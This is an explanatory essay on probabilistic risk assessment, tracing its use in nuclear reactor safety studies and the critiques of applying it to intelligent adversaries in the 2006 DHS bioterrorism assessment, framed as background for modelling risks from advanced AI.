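# Can Probabilistic Risk Assessment Be Used on AI Systems That Act Strategically or Unpredictably?

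## What is probabilistic risk assessment, and what does it assume?

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a family of methods for estimating the risk of disasters that are too rare to measure by counting past cases. Counting works for common accidents such as car crashes. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports that Americans had about 15 million car accidents in 1971 and that one in 300 killed somebody, which makes about 50,000 deaths a year. Counting could not give a similar figure for reactor meltdowns, because the commercial reactors that the NRC examined had run for a combined total of about 200 years without a meltdown. PRA instead splits the disaster into a chain of smaller events, such as a broken pipe followed by a pump that does not start. Engineers have data on how often pipes break and pumps fail, and they can use those data to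 calculate how often the whole chain should occur.

Interest in doing the same for advanced AI is recent. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to model large-scale risks with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no agreement on what those methods are. Several proposals borrow from nuclear engineering. For instance, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of AI risk partly from two engineering consultants writing about reactors and railway shipments of spent fuel.

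### Three questions

Those consultants were Kaplan and Garrick (1981), who in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* reduced any risk analysis to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answer takes the form of a list. Each line holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the complete list:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

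Engineers now call this the risk triplet. It differs from the more familiar formula, probability times consequence, which the NRC had used six years earlier. Kaplan and Garrick thought the formula misleading because a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of one death both give one expected death, yet hardly anyone would treat them alike. They preferred a curve that shows the probability of at least a given amount of damage. To draw it, the analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting from the worst. In the NRC's results for a single plant, the chance per year of an accident that kills ten or more people soon afterwards is about 1 in 3 million. The chance is 1 in 10 million for a hundred or more deaths and 1 in 100 million for a thousand or more.

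### The first full assessment

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated American reactors before the NRC, published an alarming estimate of the consequences of a worst-case accident in 1957. Its main difficulty was finding a believable probability for such an accident. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, an NRC history (Bartel, 2016), recounts that some experts refused to give a figure because doing so would lend credibility to the idea that one existed. In 1965, a contractor estimated the probability of a catastrophic accident at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. The AEC did not believe the estimate, and its staff attributed the error largely to common-cause failures, in which several safeguards fail at once for a shared reason.

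According to Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, an early calculation for NASA's Apollo programme estimated that the astronauts had an unacceptably low chance of reaching the Moon and coming home. The agency then avoided quantitative risk analysis until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try again on a much larger scale. The work took three years, 60 people and about four million dollars. The team studied two plants in detail, Surry and Peach Bottom, and estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. For the 100 reactors the United States expected to have by 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a meltdown each year. The team also estimated that most meltdowns would kill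 nobody outside the plant. The AEC no longer existed when the final report came out, so the NRC published it.

### From a starting event to an accident

The NRC team first worked out where a plant holds enough radioactive material to harm the public and what could release it. Large releases required molten fuel, so the team looked for events that might melt it. It found two broad kinds: a break that lets the cooling water escape, and a "transient", which is any condition that forces the reactor to shut down, such as the loss of an outside power line. These are the starting events, and the rest of the assessment builds on them.

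An event tree starts with one event and traces what could happen next. The team's teaching example starts with a large pipe breaking. Four systems then affect what follows: electric power, emergency cooling of the core, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air, and the containment building. The tree splits into success and failure at each system, which gives 2⁴, or 16, paths. None of the other systems can operate without electricity, and removing the paths that contradict this cuts the total by about half. The tree has no branch for partial success, so the team usually counted a system that might only partly work as failed, which errs on the side of caution.

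The frequency of a path is the frequency of its starting event multiplied by the probability of the branch taken at each fork. For example, suppose the starting event is a loss of normal cooling, which occurs 0.1 times a year. Two safeguards, A and B, can each prevent an accident on their own. Each fails once in 100 demands, and the failure of one doesn't make the other more or less likely to fail.

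| Path | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| A works | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 |
| A fails, B works | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.00099 |
| A and B both fail: accident | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00001 |

The result is 0.00001 accidents a year, or one in 100,000 years. Analysts can estimate this rate without observing for that long, because a few decades of operation would give a fair idea of the first figure, and several hundred test starts of each safeguard would be enough to estimate the other two.

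### Why a safeguard fails

Sometimes engineers can read the 0.01 straight from a test record. More often the complete system has failed too seldom for that, and they have to break it down again, this time with a fault tree. They start with an unwanted event at the top, work backward to its possible causes, and do the same for each cause until they reach parts that have failure data. Two kinds of gate connect the levels: an OR gate, where any single cause is enough, and an AND gate, where all the causes must occur together.

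The NRC team illustrated this with the loss of electric power to a plant's safety systems. Alternating current supplies the energy, and direct current runs the controls that switch it on. Losing either one disables the safety systems, so an OR gate connects the two failures to the top event. If each fails with probability 0.001, the top event has a probability of very nearly 0.002. One level down, alternating current can come from the outside grid or from the plant's own diesel generators. An AND gate connects these two failures, because both sources must fail before alternating current is lost.

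The analyst extracts the minimal cut sets from the finished tree. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. The power example has two, the failure of the direct current alone and the failure of the grid and the diesels together. A cut set with a single member marks a single point of failure, as IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* explains, so a designer can see where to add a backup before anyone has assigned a probability. The sum of the cut sets' probabilities closely approximates the probability of the top event when those probabilities are small. EPRI (2026), the research institute of the electric power industry, also trains analysts to read through the cut sets to check whether they drew the tree correctly.

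In 1972, the team planned to use only fault trees. It soon found that they worked well for analysing the failure of a single system but poorly for analysing how one safety system's behaviour changes the demands on the next. So it added event trees, and most assessments of complex plants have combined the two since.

### Putting in the numbers

A few hundred reactor-years of operation were too few to give failure rates for every valve and switch, so the NRC team used data from fossil-fuelled power stations and chemical works. It raised the rates for parts that would have to work in radiation or hot steam. It also included mistakes by operators and maintenance crews, which in many systems contributed more to failure than the hardware did. Modern PRAs also include management errors and the ageing of equipment, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear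 Terrorism* (2023).

Near misses are another source of data. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a chapter on the risk of nuclear war, illustrates this with the Concorde. The supersonic airliner had no fatal crashes until July 2000, and by a simple count it was the safest aircraft in the world. The crash that month had four steps: a tyre burst, the tyre ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down. The first two steps were already in the maintenance records. Concordes had been bursting tyres at ten to a hundred times the rate of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of those bursts had pierced a tank. Hellman argues that a PRA might well have led to the fleet being grounded before the crash.

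All of these inputs are uncertain. For most components, the NRC team allowed a factor of 10 or 100 between the lowest and highest plausible failure rates, and for a few it allowed a factor of 1,000. Analysts use Monte Carlo simulation to find out how this uncertainty affects the estimated accident frequency. They give each uncertain input a range of values, weighted by how likely each value is. A computer draws one value for every input, calculates the accident frequency, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results is the uncertainty in the estimate.

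In the example with two safeguards, suppose each failure probability has a median of 0.01 and a 90 percent chance of lying between a third of that and three times that. Analysts usually represent this with a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies by the same amount. If the computer draws the two values separately, the accident frequency keeps its median of 0.00001 a year and has a 90 percent range from about 0.000002 to 0.00005. But if safeguards A and B are pumps of the same make, the analyst is uncertain about only one number, the failure rate of that make, and the computer should use the same draw for both. The top of the range then rises to 0.00009, nearly double the earlier figure, even though nothing about the pumps has changed.

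Fresh evidence enters through Bayes' rule. Kaplan and Garrick apply it to an unplanned shutdown of the turbine at one particular plant. Let φ be the true frequency of the event and E the evidence from that plant:

p(φ | E) = p(φ) × p(E | φ) / p(E)

The first term on the right, the prior, is the analyst's opinion before looking at this plant's record, based on engineering knowledge and the experience of similar plants. The second term is the probability of seeing the record if the frequency were φ. The denominator only makes the probabilities sum to one. In the running example, suppose the prior for the starting event carries as much weight as one occurrence in ten years of observation. If ten more years pass without an occurrence, the total becomes one occurrence in twenty years, so the estimate falls from 0.1 to 0.05 a year, and the accident frequency falls with it to 0.000005.

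### What kind of probability is this?

Risk analysts distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, and both appear in the example. Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance. If a pump fails once in 100 demands, no amount of study will show beforehand whether it will fail on the next one. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, such as whether the pump's true rate is one in 100 or one in 30, which the analyst could find out by running more tests. In the example, the 0.01 expresses the aleatory uncertainty, and the range around it expresses the epistemic uncertainty.

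Statisticians have long disagreed about what "probability" means. One school holds that it is a long-run frequency, the share of many repeated trials that come out a certain way. On that view, it makes little sense to give a probability to an event that has never happened and may happen only once. The other school treats probability as a degree of belief. Kaplan and Garrick thought that the two schools were right about different things, and they gave each idea its own name. They used "frequency" for the result of an experiment, even one that nobody has carried out, and "probability" for a state of knowledge. In their example, a degree of belief of 0.632 is the confidence a person has of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a basket of 1,000 numbered lottery coupons. A full PRA reports a probability for each possible frequency, for example 90 percent confidence that an accident of a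 given size happens less than once in 50,000 years.

This lets analysts estimate the probability of events with no record, which is the purpose of PRA. It also means that a PRA result depends partly on the analyst's judgment. Kaplan and Garrick replied that two rational people with identical evidence must arrive at identical probabilities. Real assessments fall short of that ideal because experts differ over which plants count as similar and how much weight to give old data. A panel of seven experts under the physicist Hal Lewis reviewed the NRC team's work in 1978 and concluded that the team had considerably understated its uncertainties. Bartel reports that Lewis told the commissioners the uncertainties were so large that he could say nothing useful about civilian reactors based on the results. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. However, the panel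 praised the event trees and fault trees and wanted the agency to use them more widely.

The distinction matters for advanced AI because, according to Touzet and colleagues, the uncertainty is largely epistemic. They say this is because the historical record is short, outside researchers often cannot examine the models, and even developers cannot fully explain the internal workings of the systems they train.

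### What the method takes for granted

The figure of one accident in 100,000 years is only as good as four assumptions behind it.

PRA assumes that analysts can list the ways things can go wrong. Rasmussen's NRC team admitted that it could not prove its list was complete. It still had reason to be confident, because a large release was physically possible only if fuel melted, and engineers understood what melts fuel. Two months after the NRC withdrew its endorsement, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, coolant drained away, and part of the core melted. The team had warned that small leaks mattered more than the huge pipe breaks that worried regulators. But it had not listed the sequence that occurred, in which operators misread an instrument and switched off the pumps they needed.

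Kaplan and Garrick proposed covering gaps in the list with an extra category for "other" scenarios, using Bayes' rule to estimate its probability from the fact that no such scenario had yet occurred. This acknowledges the gaps, but a short record without accidents is weak evidence that the remaining risk is small. If an unlisted accident happened on average once every 200 reactor-years, there would still be a better than one-in-three chance of seeing none in the 200 reactor-years on record in 1975. That record therefore could not rule out an unlisted risk a hundred times larger than the team's estimate for a core melt. Knowledge of the physics reduces this uncertainty for nuclear plants, but Jackson and colleagues doubt that anything comparable does so for general-purpose AI systems working in open-ended settings.

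Probabilistic risk assessment also assumes that probabilities stay stable long enough to estimate. When readers asked about the chance of a meltdown in the year 2000, with perhaps 1,000 reactors running, the NRC team declined to multiply its figure by 1,000 because the reactors of 2000 would differ from those of 1975. Hellman openly assumes a constant yearly risk of nuclear war, though he judges that the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk in 66 years. A constant rate is the best he can do, since nobody knows when the next such month will come.

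A third assumption is that the analyst can model how failures depend on one another. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 gives the probability that both A and B fail only if B is equally likely to fail whether or not A does. Otherwise, the analyst must use the probability that B fails given that A has as the second factor, which requires a model of what connects them. The NRC team called this the most uncertain part of its work.

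Finally, probabilistic risk assessment assumes that the hazard does not respond to the assessment. A pipe corrodes at the same rate whether or not an engineer has rated it unlikely to break, and an earthquake is no more likely while the backup generator is under repair. But a saboteur or other intelligent adversary might wait for that repair before attacking. Many people asked the NRC team to include sabotage, but the team left it out of the calculation, saying it had found no convincing way to estimate the probability of sabotage against any target.

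## Why do critics say it fails against intelligent human adversaries?

In 2006, thirty years after the NRC team left sabotage out of its calculation, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used the same method, PRA, to assess bioterrorism, a deliberate hazard. Its Bioterrorism Risk Assessment responded to a 2004 presidential directive that called for a new assessment of the biological weapons threat every two years. Risk analysts were still arguing about the DHS assessment in 2011.

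### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

DHS wanted to rank 28 biological agents, such as anthrax, by the risk they posed as terrorist weapons. Its contractor, the research institute Battelle, used event trees, a method it took from nuclear engineering. In a briefing that DHS (2008) later released, Richard Denning of Battelle called the move from reactor accidents to bioterrorism "in general straightforward".

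The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), an outside review commissioned by DHS, counts 17 stages in the assessment's tree. A group first decides how often to attack, then picks one of eight kinds of target, one of the 28 agents and a way to spread it. Next it has to acquire the agent, produce enough of it, process it and transport it. The authorities have several chances to intercept the attack, and if they fail, they may still detect the release in time to treat people.

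Every fork in the tree had a probability, including those that represented a terrorist's decisions. Experts, most of them from Battelle, estimated a range for how likely a group was to choose each target or agent. A computer then drew 500 sets of values from the ranges, as in the Monte Carlo simulation of a reactor. According to the National Research Council, the tree had 1,184 scenarios for one agent and 192,928 for another. A typical scenario had a probability of around one in 10 billion and would kill tens of thousands of people. DHS multiplied each scenario's probability by its deaths, added up the results for each agent, and ranked the agents by total.

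### The National Research Council's review

The National Research Council's committee advised DHS not to base decisions on its terrorism risk assessment until it had corrected the assessment's faults. The main fault was that DHS had asked experts for the probability of each choice terrorists might make and entered it at the start. Terrorists, unlike storms, choose an action because of what they expect it to achieve. The committee therefore wanted the probability of each choice to be "an output of analysis, not an input". Analysts would work it out from what the group wants, what it can do and which defences it can see.

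To illustrate the difference, the committee imagined scientists discovering that one of the agents is far deadlier than anyone had thought. DHS would raise the number of deaths in its model but leave the probability that terrorists choose this agent unchanged. That probability would also stay the same if the government stockpiled a vaccine, although terrorists who heard about the vaccine might well switch to another disease.

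DHS also included a stage for repeated attacks in its tree, and assumed that the figures for the first attack would still hold for the next. The committee thought that any detected attack would change nearly every probability in the tree, as the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001 had shown. The committee also faulted the calculation of the average number of attacks in a campaign. If each further attack gets through with probability 0.9, the average is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, but the formula in the DHS report gave 1.25, and a replacement that Battelle offered gave 91.

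DHS (2008) rejected most of this in a reply to the committee's draft. It said that all but one of the supposed mathematical errors were misunderstandings, and that the remaining one had not affected the results. It also complained that the committee's interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete". The committee had based that report on briefings because, according to the National Academies, it did not receive the full assessment in time. DHS answered that it had sent copies to the chair and another member months before the interim report came out.

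DHS answered the main objection by saying that its experts had already taken the terrorists' intelligence into account, because they had discussed what terrorists want and how they make decisions before giving any probabilities. One committee member, Stephen Pollock, had agreed at a meeting in February 2007 that an analyst could condense a decision process into one number. This is a fair answer to the charge that DHS had treated terrorists like the weather, but such a number is valid only for the defences and the knowledge that the expert had in mind when giving it. The committee also doubted that anyone could estimate such numbers well for a tree with thousands of conditional choices, and it saw no evidence that the experts had.

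DHS made a stronger case against the alternatives. The committee had proposed decision trees, optimisation and game theory, in versions where the attacker picks whatever causes the most damage. DHS objected that real terrorists do not know what would cause the most damage. The US government had spent a decade building models of such attacks and still could not always predict their consequences. Predicting a terrorist's choice requires knowing what the terrorist believes will happen, and intelligence agencies know even less about terrorists' beliefs than about their actions. DHS added that terrorist groups have complicated goals that are hard to express as one quantity to maximise.

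The National Research Council accepted that its approach was conservative and thought that a defender should prepare for the worst. It cited a captured al-Qaeda training manual as evidence that at least one group wanted to do as much damage as possible. If a group wanted something else, a defence designed to minimise deaths would do better than the model predicted, so the result is a reasonable upper limit on the harm. It is a less reliable guide to spending, because money spent on preventing an attack that no group could carry out cannot be spent on stopping cruder ones.

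With its reply, DHS also published a letter from two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, who had asked seven experts whether PRA was suitable for terrorism. Five agreed that PRA and event trees were useful, including John Garrick, who had helped to define the risk triplet in 1981. The other two, Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes, had reservations about using PRA alone and wanted to add other methods. Ezell and von Winterfeldt wrote that the experts did not necessarily know the 2006 assessment and were judging the method in general, so their answers are not evidence that DHS had applied it well. The answers also contradict the committee less than DHS suggested, since the committee had recommended its alternatives "in addition to" event trees.

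### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Much of the later argument concerned a formula that defenders of PRA used to summarise terrorism risk:

Risk = probability of attack × probability that the attack succeeds, given that it occurs × consequence of a successful attack

Analysts call the three factors threat, vulnerability and consequence. DHS also used the formula to decide which power stations, bridges and other infrastructure to protect. In *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, Cox (2008) argued that the formula was a poor guide to these decisions.

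One of his objections was that the formula ignores correlations between the factors. Suppose a power station has guards on half of all nights, and an attack would succeed one time in ten on a guarded night and nine times in ten on an unguarded one. An inspector would put the station's average vulnerability at 0.5. If the chance of an attack this year is 0.1, the inspector would calculate a 0.05 chance of a successful attack. But a group that watches the station will come on an unguarded night, so the true chance is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. A second station is equally likely to be attacked and has a constant vulnerability of 0.6, so its chance of a successful attack is 0.06. The inspector would therefore protect the second station first, even though the first is in more danger.

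Strictly speaking, the inspector has misused the formula, which uses the probability of success *given that an attack occurs*. That probability is 0.9, but the inspector must already know how the group chooses its night to work this out, and the formula has no term for that choice.

Cox also argued that the risks of separate targets cannot simply be added. If a group can carry out only one attack and has ten equally attractive targets, it will probably respond to a guard at one by attacking another. Guarding that target therefore reduces the country's total risk by much less than the target's score would suggest. The scores also don't show officials where to spend money. A target with a score of 100 may be almost impossible to protect, while spending the same amount on a target with a score of 50 might halve its risk. Cox also considered all three numbers subjective and ambiguous.

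Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the formula in *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*. Steven Bennett had managed the 2006 assessment at DHS. The group regarded expected loss as a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They based their case on the view that probability is a degree of belief, so every probability depends on what the assessor currently knows. They thought this was as true of earthquakes and pumps as of terrorists, and so saw "no fundamental difference" between them.

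Ezell and von Winterfeldt had set out the practical side of this argument in the note that accompanied their 2008 letter. They accepted that the probability of attack is by far the hardest of the three numbers to assess, but argued that experts can often judge which of two attacks is more likely even when they cannot give either an absolute probability. For example, many would agree that an attack with a radiological weapon is more likely than one with a nuclear weapon, because it is easier to carry out. Analysts should reassess the probabilities when defences change. If airlines protected their aircraft against shoulder-fired missiles, terrorists might lose interest in the missiles, and analysts would lower the probability of a missile attack.

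It is hard to fault the claim that probabilities can be assigned to an adversary's actions, since anyone willing to state a degree of belief about whether a pump will fail can also state one about what a person will do. But it still has to be shown that a defender who acts on those beliefs will spend money well.

### Estimates that the attacker can read

Brown and Cox (2011) took up that question in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Gerald Brown, an operations researcher at the Naval Postgraduate School, had served on the council's committee. He and Cox used small invented examples, starting with one in which the attacker knows the assessment's findings.

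Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, based on how difficult they are. The attacker reads the ranking and avoids the top two, because the defender has probably prepared for them. The attacker also avoids the bottom two, which are probably too difficult, and carries out the third. Because the experts ranked the top two attacks as most likely, those attacks now have no chance of happening, and the ranking is wrong.

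A different attacker might have no idea which attack would work, so they might trust the defender's experts and carry out whichever attack those experts rate most likely to succeed. The experts' ranking then predicts the attack only because the attacker follows it, so a list in random order would have been equally accurate.

Updating the estimates, as Ezell and von Winterfeldt recommended, does not help against the first attacker. If the experts notice the preference for the third attack and move it to the top, the attacker reads the new list and carries out whichever attack is now third, so no published ranking can stay right for long.

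Secrecy is a better reply, because an attacker cannot react to a ranking without seeing it. DHS classified the results of its 2006 assessment, for example. But a defender cannot easily hide everything that follows from a ranking. The National Research Council pointed out that attackers can see large investments in defence and infer from them what the defender fears most. The problem of self-defeating estimates is therefore real, but its size depends on how much the attacker can see.

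### The patient attacker

The formula's second factor, the probability that an attack succeeds if it occurs, also depends on the attacker's patience. Brown and Cox imagine a target whose vulnerability changes from day to day and an attacker who waits until the chance of success reaches some minimum. A more patient attacker sets a higher minimum and waits longer, so the attacks that occur are more likely to succeed.

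Suppose the chance that an attack succeeds on any given day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so that it averages 0.5. An attacker who waits for a chance of at least 0.5 will wait two days on average and succeed 75 percent of the time. One who waits for at least 0.9 will wait about ten days on average and succeed 95 percent of the time. The target and its guards are the same in both cases, so an analyst can't tell from inspecting the target whether to use 0.75 or 0.95 as the probability of success.

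An analyst who knew something about the group's patience could allow for it, but would then be modelling how the attacker decides, as the critics had asked. The example also weakens the claim that conditioning works the same way for natural hazards, since the timing of an earthquake does not depend on how weak the building is.

### An attacker who investigates first

In Brown and Cox's main example, the attacker does not need to read anything the defender has written. A terrorist group has the resources to carry out only one of two plans. Plan A would succeed with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.6, and both sides know these figures. A successful attack would kill 1 million people if the defender has made no preparations. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, cutting deaths from that plan to 100,000, or lightly for both, cutting deaths from either to 200,000. The preparations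 do not change either plan's chance of success.

The group cares only about success, so without more information it will choose plan B. The defender can predict this and should prepare heavily for B, which leaves an expected loss of 0.6 × 100,000, or 60,000 lives. Preparing lightly for both plans would leave an expected loss of 120,000.

Now suppose the group can find out beforehand whether plan B will work. There is a 0.6 chance that it will, in which case the group carries out B and is certain to succeed. If B won't work, which has a probability of 0.4, the group turns to plan A, which has a 0.3 chance of success. The probability of a successful attack using plan A is therefore 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12.

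| Defence | Expected deaths from plan B | Expected deaths from plan A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy for B | 0.6 × 100,000 = 60,000 | 0.12 × 1,000,000 = 120,000 | 180,000 |
| Light for both | 0.6 × 200,000 = 120,000 | 0.12 × 200,000 = 24,000 | 144,000 |

Preparing lightly for both plans is now the better choice. The defender's figures of 0.3 and 0.6 were correct, but the defender wrongly concluded from them that the group would never use plan A. The probability that it would was 0.4.

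If the group can investigate both plans, the probabilities change again. Brown and Cox assume that it uses plan A whenever A will work (probability 0.3), uses plan B if only B will work (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42), and otherwise does not attack. Preparing heavily for B would now leave an expected loss of 342,000 lives, while preparing lightly for both would still leave 144,000.

The defender's knowledge is therefore consistent with a probability of 0, 0.3 or 0.4 that the group attempts plan A. (One sentence of the paper misprints the 0 as 1.) Brown and Cox call such a range of possible probabilities an uncertainty set and recommend choosing a defence that works reasonably well across all of it.

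They also suggest that a government could sometimes prevent attacks by revealing credible information about its defences. In their example, the chance of any attack falls from 1 to 0.72 when the group can investigate both plans, and they describe this as the lowest risk to the defender. But the group gives up only attacks that would have failed, and the expected loss rises. With light preparations for both plans, it is 144,000 lives, compared with 120,000 when the group can investigate nothing.

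DHS's point that real attackers are poorly informed matters because the example assumes that the group can learn *for certain* whether plan B will work. Brown and Cox also consider weaker research, which could raise B's chance of success to 0.8 or lower it to 0.4, and could move A's to 0.25 or 0.35. Even if B's chance falls to 0.4 and A's rises to 0.35, B is still the better choice, so the group will choose B and the defender should prepare heavily for it, as the simple analysis recommended. Research changes that recommendation only if it could make plan B look worse than plan A.

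The group's goals matter just as much. Suppose it wants to kill as many people as possible and can see the defences, but cannot investigate either plan. If the defender prepares heavily for B, the group will switch to A, because 0.3 × 1,000,000 is more than 0.6 × 100,000, and the expected loss is 300,000 lives. If the defender prepares lightly for both, the group will stay with B and the expected loss is 120,000. The advice has reversed again, this time because of the group's goal. DHS was right that terrorists' goals are uncertain. This is a problem for models that assume a single goal, but also for any single probability that an expert might give for plan A.

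Supporters of PRA can also reply that all the figures in the table come from ordinary probability calculations, and that an event tree could produce them if it had a branch for the group's research. A defender who is unsure whether the group can investigate plan B could assign a probability to this too. Light preparations for both plans are better if that probability is above 0.625, and heavy preparations for B are better if it is below.

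Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker may learn, but criticize them for leaving it out. The example shows that a good PRA of terrorism needs information about the attacker's informants, rehearsals and experiments, which the attacker has strong reasons to hide. It does not show that every such PRA must fail.

### A record that points the wrong way

Estimates based on a long record of past attacks can mislead, as can guesses about secret research. In Brown and Cox's last example, a defender has data on 2,111 attacks of two types and can strengthen the defences against only one type. The attackers know, but the defender does not, that well-trained elite members carried out some of the attacks and ordinary members carried out the rest.

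| Attackers | Type A: successes | Type B: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (0.50) | 10 of 11 (0.91) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (0.05) | 100 of 1,000 (0.10) |
| All, as the defender sees them | 505 of 1,100 (0.46) | 110 of 1,011 (0.11) |

Type B attacks succeed more often than type A attacks for both elite and ordinary attackers. Type A has the higher overall success rate only because elite attackers carried out most of the type A attacks. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. The defender sees only the overall rates in the bottom row, and so concludes that type A attacks are four times as likely to succeed.

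If the defender strengthens defences against type A attacks, the attackers will switch to type B. The defender expects the success rate to fall from 0.46 to 0.11, but each attacker group's rate roughly doubles. If all 2,111 attacks had been type B and each group had kept its own type B success rate, about 1,029 would have succeeded instead of 615.

Ezell and Collins (2011), in *Letter to the Editor*, replied that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know when they estimate probabilities. Brown and Cox (2011) answered in the same issue of *Risk Analysis*, in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, that analysts cannot account for knowledge they do not have. An analyst who had never heard of the elite members could think hard about the attackers' point of view and still protect the wrong target.

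One weakness of the example is that Brown and Cox do not explain why elite attackers chose type A 1,000 times when they succeeded in 10 of their 11 type B attacks. Perhaps type B attacks are expensive, or depend on opportunities that rarely arise. If so, the elite attackers might not be able to switch to type B in large numbers, and the success rate would not double. Still, the defender could not work this out from the bottom row, because the effect of a new defence depends on why the attackers behaved as they did, and figures for threat and vulnerability do not include that information.

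Ezell and Collins also complained that Brown and Cox had used toy examples and had not proved that their own methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox correctly replied that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Their examples do refute the claim that the formula is a generally reliable guide to spending. But the examples use invented numbers, so they cannot show how often the formula gives bad guidance in practice.

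### How well do experts predict attackers?

Brown and Cox cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgement* (2005), which they read as showing that experts tend to do slightly worse than random guessing when they predict what other nations, combatants or political leaders will do. They add that an expert can do worse than chance for a purely logical reason. If attackers learn what the expert predicted and avoid it, the prediction will always be wrong, whereas a random guess would sometimes be right.

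Ezell and Collins objected to this view of the intelligence agencies. They pointed to a crisis warning system that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing to required standards of 80 percent accuracy and 70 percent precision. Brown and Cox responded by citing Sean O'Brien, who reported in a 2010 evaluation of the system that very simple models could come close to both standards using little more than the recent past, the size of a country's population and whether it had mountains. These models were useless in practice because they missed the start and end of every conflict.

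A useless model can score well. If a country's situation changes in one month out of 20, a model that always predicts no change is right 95 percent of the time. But it is wrong every time something changes, and those are the months that matter to a country worried about a new kind of attack.

This evidence supports less than Brown and Cox claim. O'Brien's finding shows that the standards were too easy to meet, but a system that met them could still have had skill. Tetlock's experts were forecasting politics in general, and Brown and Cox cite no test of forecasts about which weapon or target a terrorist group will choose. But DHS had no such test either, and it had asked experts for thousands of probabilities without evidence that people can estimate them. The reactor engineers of 1975, by contrast, could at least check many of their failure rates against the records of real pumps and valves.

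### What is left of the objections

Ezell and colleagues were right that a person's choice can have a probability, which the critics did not refute, and that analysts can revise that probability when they learn more. But revision comes too late if the first sign that the attacker has learned something is the attack itself. Brown and Cox's argument about research is therefore their most damaging. It applies even if the assessment is secret and the experts are honest and well calibrated, and the defender cannot fix the problem by collecting more data on past attacks.

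This criticism applies only to part of the tree, however. The attacker does not choose whether a culture grows, whether a sensor detects it or how many people fall ill. One of the committee's own proposals kept probabilities for these events and changed only the forks where terrorists decide. An analyst can also leave out the probability of attack and estimate conditional risk, the harm to expect if a particular attack takes place. Even then, the analyst has to specify who is attacking, because a patient or well-informed group will succeed more often against the same defences.

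## What methods were built for risks from intelligent adversaries?

The critics of the 2006 bioterrorism assessment also proposed replacements. The National Research Council's committee printed three of them in the appendices to its 2008 report, and other risk analysts have added more. Some of these methods have the analyst predict the attacker's choice from what the attacker wants and knows. In others, the analyst prepares for the worst choice or assumes that an attack takes place, without predicting what the attacker will choose.

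### Decision trees drawn from the attacker's side

Every fork in an event tree is a chance event. A decision tree also has forks where a person chooses, and the analyst assumes that this person takes the branch with the best expected result for them. *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2009) uses this approach to model bioterrorism.

The National Research Council's committee had already listed the changes that would turn DHS's event tree into a terrorist's decision tree. At each point where terrorists make a decision, they would choose the branch with the highest expected damage. American countermeasures would stay in the tree as chance events, because a terrorist can't be sure how they will turn out. DHS would replace the ranges of probabilities with single probabilities, and the elaborate models of deaths with a simple one. It would also delete the stages for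 how often a group attacks and whether it attacks again, which the committee considered the most troublesome in the tree.

The analyst solves such a tree from the end backward. In Brown and Cox's example, a group cares only about success and can research plan B (0.6 chance of success) before choosing between it and plan A (0.3). The group's last decision comes after the research, when it chooses B if B will work and A if not. Before the research, its chance of success is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.72. Without the research it would be 0.6, so the group should do the research. The calculation also gives the probability that the group attempts plan A, 0.4, so experts don't have to estimate it.

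In the Newswise press release *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk*, Parnell said that treating an adversary's decisions as chance events can change the ranking of risks and may understate them. Averaging over the attacker's options can understate the risk because the average is never higher than the worst option. Suppose plan A would kill 300,000 people on average and plan B, for which the defender has prepared heavily, would kill 60,000. A group that can see this preparation and wants to kill as many people as possible will switch to plan A, but an expert who thinks the plans equally likely will report 180,000 expected deaths.

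Parnell and colleagues would still use PRA to assess what an adversary can do, how vulnerable each target is and how much harm an attack would cause.

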